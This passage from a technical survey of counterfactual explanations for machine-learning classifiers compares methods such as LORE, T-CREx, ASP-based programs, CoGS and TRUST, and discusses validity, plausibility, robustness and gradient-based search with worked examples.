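| c-hit | The counterfactual examples | 0.588 | 0.494 |

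The fidelity of 0.993 was measured on the inputs that the tree learned from. C-hit matters more to someone who wants a counterfactual example, and LORE's c-hit means that about four in ten of its examples did not get the class that the tree predicted for them. The four other ways of choosing neighbours in the study did worse, with c-hits between 0.349 and 0.501.

Much of this is probably due to the contrastive examples lying right beside the tree's thresholds, where a small error can put them on the wrong side. In the loan example, if the classifier's real limit were 950 rather than 900, an income of 901 would not change the decision. Similar examples are much safer, as the local fidelity of 0.959 indicates, because most inputs covered by the factual rule are not so close to a threshold.

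Average fidelity hides differences between the leaves of a tree. *ReasonX* defines fidelity separately for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the classifier agrees with the tree there. A counterfactual rule that ends in a leaf with low fidelity deserves less trust.

The simplest remedy is to run the classifier on every example. A later version of LORE does this and discards any example that the classifier doesn't assign to the intended class. Before training the tree, LORE also finds hundreds of nearby inputs to which the classifier gave the other class. The closest of these is a valid counterfactual example even if the tree makes mistakes, although it may differ from the instance on more features than necessary.

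Another weakness is that the neighbours are partly random, so two runs on the same instance can produce different rules. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times per instance and measured how much the features in the factual rules overlapped. For neural networks, the average overlap was 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the dataset; an overlap of 1 would mean the same features every time. The later version trains trees on several neighbourhoods and merges them into one tree, which makes the rules more stable. It also accepts constraints, such as "sex cannot change".

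A single tree for all instances would avoid the randomness, but it has to approximate the classifier's whole boundary. When Guidotti and colleagues tried this, fidelity on the german data was 0.571, compared with 0.988 for the local trees. On compas, the global trees were 12 levels deep and the local ones fewer than five, so the global rules were also harder to read. The comparison somewhat favours the local trees, because each only has to fit its own neighbourhood. At the instance itself, the gap on the german data was much smaller (0.880 against 0.925).

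Rules that no one can act on may still be informative. In an illustration based on COMPAS, the classifier predicts that a defendant is high risk because the defendant is 39 or younger, has a previous offence and is African-American. One of the counterfactual rules changes only the race, to Native American. The rule is useless as advice to the defendant, but an auditor would want to know about it and could check it by submitting the changed case to the classifier.

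### One set of rules for everybody

LORE starts from scratch for every instance. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, compute the rules once and then look up the best one for each person. In their method, T-CREx, a rule is a box, which means a range of values for each feature, such as "age over 25 and income between $30,000 and $50,000". Features that the rule does not mention can take any value. A box is a valid rule if it meets two requirements:

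- It contains at least a share ρ of all realistic inputs.
- The classifier gives the target class to at least a share τ of the realistic inputs in the box.

In practice, a dataset stands in for "all realistic inputs". With ρ = 0.02, τ = 0.9 and a dataset of 1,000 past applicants, a box must contain at least 20 applicants, and the classifier must approve at least 90% of them.

T-CREx takes its boxes from a surrogate tree, which it trains on the dataset with the classifier's outputs as labels. It requires every leaf to contain at least a fraction ρ of the data. Every node corresponds to a box, including internal nodes, so a tree with 37 leaves provides 73 candidates. T-CREx keeps the boxes that reach the threshold τ, except those inside a larger box that also reaches it.

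The share τ refers to the classifier's outputs, not the tree's predictions. The tree only supplies candidate boxes, so if it imitates the classifier poorly, the result is fewer or smaller boxes rather than false rules. The guarantee is still approximate, because T-CREx estimates the share from the same data used to build the tree, and with τ = 0.9 up to a tenth of these inputs may get a class other than the rule's. The guarantee also doesn't cover unrealistic inputs in the box.

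T-CREx then has to decide which rule to show to whom. The cost of a rule for a particular person is the number of features that the person would have to change, minus the share of realistic inputs in the box. Fewer changes always win, and the share decides between rules that require equally many. To find the cheapest rule for everyone, T-CREx proceeds as follows:

1. Extend the edges of all the boxes until they divide the whole feature space into cells.
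2. Pick one point in each cell and find its cheapest rule. This rule is the cheapest for the entire cell, because all points in a cell have to change the same features to reach a given box.
3. Train a second tree that merges cells with the same cheapest rule into larger boxes, called metarules.

For the target "high income" on the adult dataset, this produced two rules and five metarules. One metarule applies to an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. To get the prediction "high income", this person would have to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours a week. At 55, the same person would fall under a different metarule and would also have to work at least 41 hours.

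The conditions to keep resemble the support of a CFXp, except that they are ranges and come without a proof. Because they are ranges, the 45-year-old can take up to six years to get a degree before the rule stops applying.

Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with LORE and two other rule-based methods: RF-OCSE, which is for random forests, and AReS, which learns rules for groups of people. They used the methods to explain boosted trees on nine two-class datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which T-CREx came first.

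| Criterion | T-CREx came first on | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases in the box with the target class | 8 | τ = 0.99 |
| Share of all test cases that the box contains | 9 | τ = 0.9 |
| Few features to change | 5 | τ = 0.9 |
| Short rules | 7 | τ = 0.9 |
| Few different rules for all test cases together | 8 | Both |
| Speed | 9 | Both |

The criteria favour T-CREx to some extent, because it searches for large boxes that many people can share, while LORE searches for rules that fit one neighbourhood. But T-CREx did well on a criterion that it does not use, the distance from the instance to the nearest point in the box. Its boxes were closer than those of LORE and AReS on seven datasets. RF-OCSE usually found the closest boxes, but many of these contained no test cases.

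T-CREx was much faster than AReS. It took less than five seconds for all the test cases in all nine datasets together, while AReS took about 13 times as long for an average single case in one of them. This advantage may not hold for data with many features, because the number of cells can grow exponentially as features are added. Using more trees as surrogates did not reliably make the rules more accurate, so Bewley and colleagues recommend starting with one.

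T-CREx can't yet exclude impossible changes. In a test with 23 patients whom the classifier had predicted to have diabetes, the best counterfactual rule for 12 of them was a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30. Seven of the 12 were over 30, and six of these already had a low enough glucose level, so the only change that would satisfy the rule was to be younger.

### Counterfactual examples as solutions of a logic program

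Excluding such changes is easy if the search is a logic program. In answer-set programming, the user writes facts and rules of the form "this is true if those are true". A solver then looks for stable models, which are sets of facts that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing the rules do not justify. A program can have several stable models. If each describes one way to change the prediction, the solver produces a list of counterfactual examples.

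Bertossi (2020), in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, wrote a general program of this kind, called a counterfactual intervention program. In words, its main rules are:

- Start with the instance.
- If the current version still has the original class, give one feature a different value.
- Never return to the instance.
- Stop when the class changes.
- List the features on which the result differs from the instance.

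As an example, take a classifier with three yes/no features that puts (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) in class 0 and the other five inputs in class 1. The instance is (0, 1, 1), in class 1. An extended version of the paper, *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020), includes the code for this example, and the solver finds three stable models:

| Path | Features changed |
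|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 1) | x2 |
| (0, 1, 1) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 0) | x2, x3 |
| (0, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 1) → (1, 0, 1) | x1, x2 |

The two longer paths include an unnecessary change, since switching x2 is enough. Bertossi removes them by adding weak constraints, which the solver may violate, but as few times as possible. Each changed feature counts as one violation, so only (0, 0, 1) remains.

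Each feature also gets a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the number of features in the smallest contrastive explanation that includes it, or 0 if there is none. Here x2 scores 1, and x1 and x3 score 0. If a prediction changed only when two features changed together, each of the two would score ½.

This method doesn't need a surrogate. The program can call the classifier as an external function, for example one written in Python, to get the class of each new version, so every result is certain to have the other class. If the classifier is a decision tree or a list of rules, the user can write it directly into the program. But the solver has to consider all combinations of feature values, and numerical features have to be divided into intervals first. Bertossi calls this the "ideal" version and suggests limiting the search to a sample of the data where it is impractical. For some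 classifiers that are themselves fast to run, deciding whether a feature's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so no quick method is known for all cases.

Adding knowledge about the world to the program takes only a line or two. Bertossi's example is a moving company whose classifier rejects Mary, a 28-year-old who can lift heavy loads. Changing her gender to male gets her the job, which shows that the classifier discriminates. A constraint can prevent the program from generating people over 80 who can lift. A rule can also make one change trigger another. For example, if every man under 70 who weighs more than 100 pounds counts as able to lift, changing an applicant's gender can also change whether they count as able to lift.

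### Changes that have consequences

*Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) presents CoGS, a method built around the fact that one change can cause others. It uses decision rules, which specify when the outcome is unfavourable, and causal rules, which specify which changes cause others. A solver then plans a path from the instance to a state where the causal rules are satisfied and the decision rules no longer apply.

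Suppose a bank refuses a loan to John because his credit score is 599 or lower. Most methods would tell him to raise his score, but he cannot do that directly. With the causal rule that clearing his debt raises his score, CoGS finds this path:

1. John pays off his debt, which is a direct action.
2. His credit score rises to 620 as a consequence.
3. The rule for refusal no longer applies, and the bank approves the loan.

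A method that only counts changed features would select the impossible advice, because raising the score takes one change and this path takes two. A constraint that excludes high scores combined with large debts would rule out the bad example, but it would not show which of the two features John should act on.

The rules can come from the user or from FOLD-SE, a program that learns rules from data. On the adult dataset, CoGS changed an unmarried 28-year-old man's relationship to "husband", and his marital status changed to "married" as a causal effect. Yu and colleagues had mined the same connection as a constraint. It is hardly causal, since both features describe the same fact, but data alone would not reveal this, so a person has to approve the rules that FOLD-SE proposes. The path also ends with a capital gain of more than $6,849 instead of $6,000, although it lists no action that would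 increase it.

The solver, s(CASP), treats "if" as "if and only if". Given a rule that clearing the debt raises the score, the score cannot rise unless John clears the debt. This prevents effects without a cause, but it also excludes every cause missing from the rules, such as John getting the bank to correct an error in his credit record.

CoGS took 1.1 to 3.2 seconds to find one path on three datasets, with rules that used only four to seven features. Dasgupta names the long computing time as a limitation. However, one path can represent a range of values, so the results cover many cases. CoGS found 112 sets of counterfactuals for adult, 240 for german and 78 for a used-car dataset.

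CoGS works on decision rules, so a neural network must first be approximated by rules, and the path CoGS finds is only as reliable as that approximation. The single-author paper leaves this step to future work, but *CoGS* (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2024) already presents the method as suitable for any type of model. *MC3G* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) does too, and also warns that explanations can inadvertently reveal a company's proprietary algorithm. A more faithful surrogate makes this problem worse, since a readable model with perfect fidelity would be a complete copy of the classifier.

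### A classifier that consists of rules

A classifier doesn't need a surrogate if its own rules are readable. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui et al., 2026) uses a Tsetlin machine, which learns clauses such as "age ≤ 73 and positive lymph nodes ≤ 4". Half of the clauses vote for class 1 and half for class 0. A clause votes only if the input meets all its conditions, and the class with more votes wins.

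The clauses are the model's own rules, so their fidelity to the model is not in question. However, meeting a clause's conditions does not guarantee the prediction, because it adds only one vote for a class and the clauses for the other class may outvote it.

The method, TRUST, uses a probabilistic version of the machine. Here the conditions in a clause are not completely fixed, because the model has learned a probability for including each of them. It draws the clauses at random many times, and the average result is its confidence in class 1. The user chooses a target confidence t, and TRUST looks for the closest input x whose confidence M(x) is near it:

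minimise d(v, x), subject to |M(x) − t| ≤ ε

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. It would work with any classifier that gives probabilities. The method uses the clauses only after the search, to explain why one example is more reliable than another.

Abeyrathna and colleagues tested targets of 0.50 and 0.85 with a tolerance ε of 0.1, on ten instances from each of four small datasets. To measure robustness, they added a little noise to each example 50 times and counted how often it kept the target class.

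| Dataset | Target 0.50: confidence | Target 0.50: robustness | Target 0.85: confidence | Target 0.85: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two features | 0.452 | 0.347 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| Artificial, five features | 0.506 | 0.523 | 0.809 | 1.000 |
| Iris (flowers) | 0.417 | 0.216 | 0.777 | 0.925 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 0.883 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

On the first three datasets, the higher target made the examples far more robust. With the lower target and a tolerance of 0.1, an input with a confidence of 0.4 counts as a success even though its class has not changed. The average confidence for this target was below 0.5 on two datasets, so many of these examples were probably not counterfactuals, despite a reported success rate of 100%. On the Haberman data, the search far overshot the lower target, with an average confidence of 0.883. The examples for the higher target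 were closer to the instances, at an average distance of 0.099 compared with 0.277, so the search had clearly not found the closest inputs for the lower target.

The model predicted that one of the Haberman patients, a 56-year-old woman with nine positive lymph nodes, would not survive for five years. TRUST reduced the number of nodes to four for the lower target and to two for the higher target. The clauses help explain the difference between these examples. Both satisfy the clause "age ≤ 73 and positive lymph nodes ≤ 4", which votes for survival. But with a probability of about 0.225, the model draws a stricter version of this clause with a limit of three nodes, and then only the example with two nodes gets the vote.

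## When an example counts as valid

TRUST did not require a change of class for "success", and researchers use "valid" just as loosely. "Valid" can mean that the classifier gives a particular point another class, that a set of changes is certain to work, or that the change will still work by the time someone has made it.

### Running the classifier again

In the weakest sense, a counterfactual example is valid if the classifier gives it the intended class. A similar example is valid if it keeps the class of the instance. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) gives the usual measure for N instances:

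validity = (1/N) Σ I(κ(x′ᵢ) = c′ᵢ)

Here x′ᵢ is the example for the i-th instance, c′ᵢ is the intended class, and I(...) works as in LORE's fitness functions. If nine out of ten examples get their intended classes, the validity is 0.9.

If N leaves out the instances for which a method found no example, a method that fails on hard cases will look better than it is. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore report both coverage, the share of requests that produce an example, and the validity of the examples produced. One of the methods they tested, ROAR-LIME, returned an example for every wine in a wine-quality dataset, but only 72.8% of these examples were valid.

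ROAR-LIME uses a LIME surrogate to select its changes, but the classifier may not give the changed example the same class as the surrogate does. LORE's c-hit was low for a similar reason. The only way to find out which class the classifier gives is to run it on the example.

A reasoner proves that its witness is valid for the encoded model. The encoded model and the program that the bank uses can still classify the witness differently if the translation into constraints contains a mistake or the solver rounds numbers differently. This is most likely for witnesses that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. Running the classifier once on the witness is enough to check it, but a single run cannot confirm a guarantee about a whole region.

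### Weak, sceptical and strong validity

Amgoud and Cooper define stricter kinds of validity. In their framework, an explanation E is a set of feature values, and an explainer is a function that returns explanations for any classifier and instance v. Five of their nine axioms matter here:

- Weak validity: replacing v's values with those in E changes the class.
- Strong validity: every input that contains the values in E has a different class from v, whatever its other values are.
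- Sceptical validity: if E consists of values that v has, every input that differs from v on exactly these features has another class, whatever the new values are.
- Novelty: E contains none of v's values.
- Success: the explainer returns at least one explanation for every instance.

For the woman whose loan application the bank refused, "income = £45,000" is weakly valid. It isn't strongly valid, because with a second open loan she would have only 25 points. Her present value, "income = £30,000", isn't sceptically valid, because an income of £31,000 would not get her the loan either.

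Ideally, an explainer would always return an answer, list only the values that have to change, and guarantee that the change works. These are the axioms of success, novelty and strong validity, and Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy all three. Their proof uses a classifier with six inputs, but exclusive-or is enough to show the problem. This classifier has two yes/no features and predicts class 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For the instance (0, 0), in class 0, there are three sets of new values:

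| New values | Result if the rest stays the same | Is another class guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | (1, 0), class 1 | No, (1, 1) is in class 0 |
| x2 = 1 | (0, 1), class 1 | No, (1, 1) is in class 0 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | (1, 1), class 0 | No, the class stays the same |

Setting x1 = 1 and also fixing x2 = 0 restores the guarantee, because (1, 0) is the only input with both values. But the instance already has x2 = 0, so this explanation violates novelty. This is the same compromise as in a CFXp, where x1 is the feature to change and x2 is the support. So for some classifiers, no algorithm could guarantee a change of class without a support.

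Different combinations of axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. The paper illustrates them with a classifier that suggests where to take a friend. It predicts the beach if the day is hot. It predicts the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it predicts the cinema.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Always exists? |
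|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every input without all of these values is in another class | "Hot" for the beach | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Replacing exactly these values changes the class, whatever the new values are | "Mild" for a climber on a mild day | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Every input with these values is in another class | "Reading" against the mountain | Yes |
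| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but using only values that the instance lacks | "Hot" against the cinema, for a reader on a freezing day | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | These new values change the class if everything else stays the same | "Skiing" for a reader on a freezing day | Yes |

The last type gives the weakest guarantee. Skiing makes the classifier predict the mountain on a freezing day, but on a mild day it would still predict the cinema. Nearly all existing methods produce this type, including those that look for the nearest input in another class. This type is also much easier to check. For classifiers written as logical formulas, checking a global or sceptical sufficient reason is co-NP-complete, so no fast method is known.

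Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best because they are short. They base this on earlier research in cognitive science and did not test it on users. Such reasons are also rare when features have many values. The loan applicant has no sceptical necessary reason, because whichever features she changes, some of the possible new values would still lead to refusal.

### Looking for exceptions to a rule

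*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) tested how often published methods produce rules with exceptions. It compared Anchors with MinSetCover, which looks for the shortest rule that has no exceptions in a dataset. Each method explained 10,000 predictions from a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. About 87.0% of the rules from Anchors and 97.4% of those from MinSetCover had exceptions somewhere in the feature space.

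Geng and colleagues looked for the exceptions with GeCo, a program that uses a genetic algorithm to search for counterfactual examples. Suppose a bank has refused Alice, who has ten open accounts, and the rule is "if an applicant has ten open accounts, refuse". GeCo must keep the ten accounts but can change anything else about her. If it finds an applicant whom the classifier approves, the rule has an exception. MinSetCover would check only past customers with ten accounts, and there may be very few of them.

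The exceptions also show how to repair a rule. In the paper's example, the bank refuses a 50-year-old customer with four accounts, an income of 500 and debts of 10,000. The first rule is "if age is at most 50 and there are at least four accounts, refuse". The search finds two exceptions, one customer with five accounts and an income of 900 and another with an income of 600 and debts of 2,000. Adding the condition "income is at most 500" excludes both, and the search starts again with the longer rule.

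The percentages are high partly because Geng and colleagues counted a rule as faulty if it had a single exception, while Anchors is designed only to find rules that are right with high probability. Some exceptions may also describe people who could not exist, and Anchors did much better when Yu and colleagues excluded such inputs.

An exception may still exist even if the search finds none. Geng and colleagues built their own rules with GeCo's help, but for neural networks, between 1% and 23% of these rules still had exceptions that GeCo had missed, depending on the algorithm and dataset. An exact check would have been easy for the decision tree, because a rule has an exception if and only if its conditions are compatible with a path to the other class.

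Artificial classifiers allowed a cleaner test because each consisted of a single known rule. When the classifier's rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from MinSetCover had no exceptions. Both algorithms that used GeCo recovered the correct rule every time.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

The reverse test takes an input that the rule covers, changes it to violate the rule's conditions, and checks whether the prediction changes. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, attributes this test to Pornprasit and colleagues (2021) and says it can be scored by counting how many of the changed inputs get a different class or by measuring how much the predicted probability shifts. If breaking the rule makes little difference to the prediction, the rule may not reflect how the classifier decides.

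This test doesn't measure whether a rule is true. In the three-feature classifier, the rule "if x3 = 1, the class is 1" has no exceptions, but breaking it for (1, 1, 1) does not change the class. The rule "if x2 = 0, the class is 0" is wrong for half of the inputs it covers, yet breaking it for (1, 0, 0) does change the class.

A similar example keeps the rule's conditions, so the rule must have no exceptions. The second test is more relevant to contrastive examples, which need a rule whose violation changes the class. Its score depends on how much the test changes the input. Replacing the applicant's income of £30,000 with incomes around £31,000 would change no predictions, but using incomes around £60,000 would change nearly all of them.

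### Is the example plausible?

An example can have the right class and still describe someone who is very unlikely to exist. Constraints rule out impossible combinations but not unlikely ones, such as a 19-year-old with an income of £2 million. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) warns that a search that optimises a single score without checking plausibility can recommend such cases.

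Most measures of plausibility compare the example with the training data. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the average distance to the q nearest training points:

(1/q) Σ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖

*Fair Recourse for All* uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress typical inputs and restore them. If it restores an example badly, the example is probably unusual. *CONFEX* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. The result is +1 if the example fits the data and −1 if not.

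Different measures can rank the same methods differently. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) compared their method, PSCE, with two others on five datasets. PSCE favours inputs that are likely under a generative model, and it had the best "implausibility" score on every dataset. On breast cancer data, however, one version of PSCE had the worst result on IM1, a related measure that uses a separate autoencoder for each class. Lower IM1 scores are better, and it scored 1.55, compared with 1.20 and 1.12 for the other methods.

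It is also unclear whether any of these scores reflects what people think of the explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared widely used automated measures with human ratings of the same explanations. Combining more measures did not improve predictions of the ratings for new explanations, and often made the predictions worse.

The simplest way to get a plausible example is to choose a real case. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) takes the nearest training case whose label in the data differs from the classifier's prediction for the instance. But the classifier may misclassify that case and give it the same class as the instance, which would make the example realistic but invalid.

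### Is it connected to real cases?

Classifiers sometimes assign a class to a small region without support from the training data. A random forest, for example, may have a pocket of approvals surrounded by refusals, even though no approved training case falls inside it. A counterfactual search can easily end up in such a pocket.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual example justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. Checking every point on a path is impossible with queries alone, so they use a chain of points instead. All the points must have the same class, and each must be less than a distance ε from the next. The test for one instance has four steps:

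1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case in the other class, and draw a ball around the instance that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points in the ball and keep those in the other class.
3. Link all points that are less than ε apart. Those linked to the training case are justified.
4. Sample further and further outside the ball to see whether the remaining groups connect to other training cases. Groups that never connect are unjustified.

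The table gives the results for random forests with 200 trees.

| Dataset | Instances with unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston (house prices) | 63% | 16.0% |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 81% | 26.6% |

Laugel and colleagues then ran three methods on the instances with the highest risk, where at least a quarter of the points were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting examples were justified, depending on the method and dataset. LORE, which they modified to return examples instead of rules, had the highest share of justified examples on every dataset, though it tied with another method on one.

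Whether an unjustified example is bad depends on its purpose. A doctor who wants to learn about a disease has no use for a prediction that no medical case supports. But the example is useful for auditing the classifier, because the classifier does make that prediction.

A justified example can also be misleading. The loan applicant who falsely declares two pets scores 36 points and gets the loan. If we raise her income to £45,000 and then remove the pets one at a time, the classifier approves the application at every step, so her adversarial example is connected to an ordinary approval. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples meet their criterion.

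Sampling can miss a narrow connection between two groups, but a CFXp can sometimes prove that a connection exists. If a correctly classified training case has all the values the CFXp fixes, every point on the straight line between that case and the witness has the new class. This is more likely to work for tree ensembles than for neural networks, whose CFXps fix more features.

### Can the person make the change?

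Researchers usually treat actionability as a constraint. *Fair Recourse for All* lets users specify which features they are willing to change. Two typical rules from Geng and colleagues are that gender must stay the same and that age must rise by at least four years if education level rises. Researchers can then count the people for whom a method finds a valid example that meets the constraints.

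Many methods can't handle such constraints. Geng and colleagues tested 13 counterfactual methods and found that only GeCo reliably handled flexible constraints while avoiding unnecessary changes. They helped develop GeCo, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The constraints may leave no example, so actionability can violate the axiom of success, as Amgoud and Cooper note. Suppose the loan applicant can change only the amount and the number of open loans. Her income and lack of pets are a sufficient reason for the refusal, which proves that nothing she can do will change the decision. A numerical search would find no example, and she would not know whether to keep looking.

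The list of changeable features is also a crude substitute for knowing someone's circumstances. Two applicants may both be able to change their income in principle, but one may be caring for a sick parent and have no time for a second job. The list also has no category for features like John's credit score, which he could change only indirectly.

Altmeyer and colleagues change the classifier instead of the search. In each round of training, they pick some inputs and target classes at random, search for counterfactuals, and train the classifier on the results together with real cases from the target classes. They aim to make the classifier's counterfactuals plausible and actionable. This doesn't help someone who needs an explanation from a classifier already in use.

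### Does it survive small errors?

Few people will match an example exactly. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* measures how likely the prediction is to stay close to the desired one after a small random error δ. For a classifier, this becomes:

robustness = P(κ(x′ + δ) = c′)

The loan applicant's counterfactual example, with an income of £45,000, only just qualifies for approval. If her actual income is as likely to be slightly lower as slightly higher, the example's robustness is about ½. At £50,000, she could fall short by up to £5,000 and still get the loan. Robustness depends on the errors we expect, and most studies assume random noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative, computing whole regions of counterfactuals that remain valid under small errors.

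Errors in the instance matter too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) point out that two very similar applicants may get quite different advice, which is unfair if one of them has to do much more. They change the instance slightly at random and measure the average distance between the old and new counterfactuals.

For a linear classifier with d features, if the noise in each feature has a variance of 1, the average squared distance between the counterfactuals for the original and noisy instances is d − 1. The closest counterfactual is the nearest point on the decision boundary, so noise at right angles to the boundary doesn't move it, while noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it along the boundary. With 30 features, the noise moves the instance by an average squared distance of 30 and its counterfactual by 29, so the advice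 changes slightly less than the applicant does. A large distance alone is therefore not evidence of unfair advice.

### Does it survive a change of model?

Even a proven guarantee holds only for the current model. A bank may retrain its classifier before the applicant has found a better-paid job, and the new version may refuse her. Kostrzewa and Zięba measure the probability that an example keeps its intended class when another model f replaces the current one:

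R = P(f(x′) = c′), with f drawn from a set of possible new models

The important choice is which models to include. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and created 200 changed versions of each, using eight kinds of change. Small random changes to the weights altered 0.95% of predictions on the test data, while retraining on a random resample of the training data altered 4.92%.

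The table shows the average share of changed models for which the examples stayed valid, and the examples' distance from the instance. The distance measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation.

| Method | Breast cancer: still valid | Distance | HELOC (credit): still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
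| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

APΔS and RNCE both come with guarantees. APΔS guarantees with high probability that an example stays valid under random changes to the weights up to a given size. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its examples stayed valid under such changes, but only 11% did when the network was retrained from different starting weights. The guarantee does not cover retraining, so the lower figure does not contradict it.

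Allowing for larger changes does not solve this, because two networks can make almost the same predictions with very different weights. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit according to how much the weights differed between retrained networks, the limit was at least 80 times as high on the breast cancer data, and APΔS found no example in 15 attempts.

RNCE proves that an example stays valid for every weight change within a small interval. Its examples also survived nearly all the retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the way they retrained the networks. A different retraining procedure could invalidate many of the examples without contradicting the proof.

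RobX has no guarantee in this comparison. It checks how stable the current model's prediction is around an example and, if necessary, moves the example towards a stable training case. This worked best, but the examples were farther from the original cases. On the credit data, the strict version increased the distance by 43% compared with the balanced version, without making the examples noticeably more robust. To follow its advice, an applicant might have to earn far more than the bank would ever require. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user choose the level of robustness by setting a minimum for the average probability that a group of models gives the intended class.

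Duell and Fan's guarantee uses probabilities instead of limits on individual weights. They treat the model's weights as uncertain, with one probability distribution before an update and another after it. If p₁ is the probability of the intended class before the update and p₂ the probability after it, then:

p₂ ≥ p₁ − 2√(D/2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the weights has changed. If p₁ is 0.95, the example is certain to stay above 0.5 as long as D is at most 0.101. This bound is stricter than necessary. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the factor 2 in front of the root can be dropped, which raises the limit on D to 0.405.

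They tested the bound on breast cancer data by training a network on 95% of the data and adding the rest in steps of 1%. D never exceeded 0.0005, the bound never fell below 0.968, and the actual probability stayed above 0.997. But they updated only the last layer of the network, with a very low learning rate, and found that larger updates made the bound much less useful. The bank also can't calculate D until it has updated the model, so it can't give the applicant this guarantee in advance unless it commits to keeping its updates small.

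## Comparison with gradient-based counterfactual search

The guarantees behind sufficient reasons and CFXps come from a reasoner that has the complete model, and reasoners can only handle fairly small models. Gradient search only uses the slope of the model's output at one input after another, which is quick to compute even for a very large neural network. However, it finds a single point and gives no guarantee about the inputs around it.

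### Wachter's objective

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs on the training data are about right. Wachter and colleagues leave the weights alone and adjust the input instead. For an instance v and a target output y′, they look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(v, x′)

Here f is the model's numerical output and d is a distance, such as L1 with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the output equals the target. The weight λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to distance. In practice, the program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to the target.

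To minimise the objective, the program calculates the gradient, which lists how steeply the objective rises as each feature increases, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Wachter and colleagues use ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, but report that any optimiser able to train the classifier works about equally well. The search can end in a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse although a better point exists elsewhere, so they start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

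Gradient-based search can return impossible values for features that have no intermediate values. In the law school data, race was either 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Limiting the range to 0–1 would remove the negative values but not the fractions. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, then keeping the closer result. With ten yes/no features, the same solution would take 1,024 runs.

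### A worked case

In this example, a classifier with two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 2, predicts class 1 when 2x1 + x2 − 3 ≥ 0. The instance (0.5, 1) has a score of −1, so it is in class 0. The table shows a gradient search with squared L2 distance, a target score of 0, λ = 1 and a step size of 0.05.

| Step | x1 | x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
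| 2 | 0.78 | 1.14 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 1.156 | −0.22 |
| After many steps | 0.833 | 1.167 | −0.167 |

At the start, the distance is zero and only the loss has a slope, −4 for x1 and −2 for x2, so the first step raises x1 by 0.2 and x2 by 0.1. Later steps are shorter because the distance term increasingly pulls the point back. The search settles where the slopes of the loss and the distance term cancel, and that point is still in class 0.

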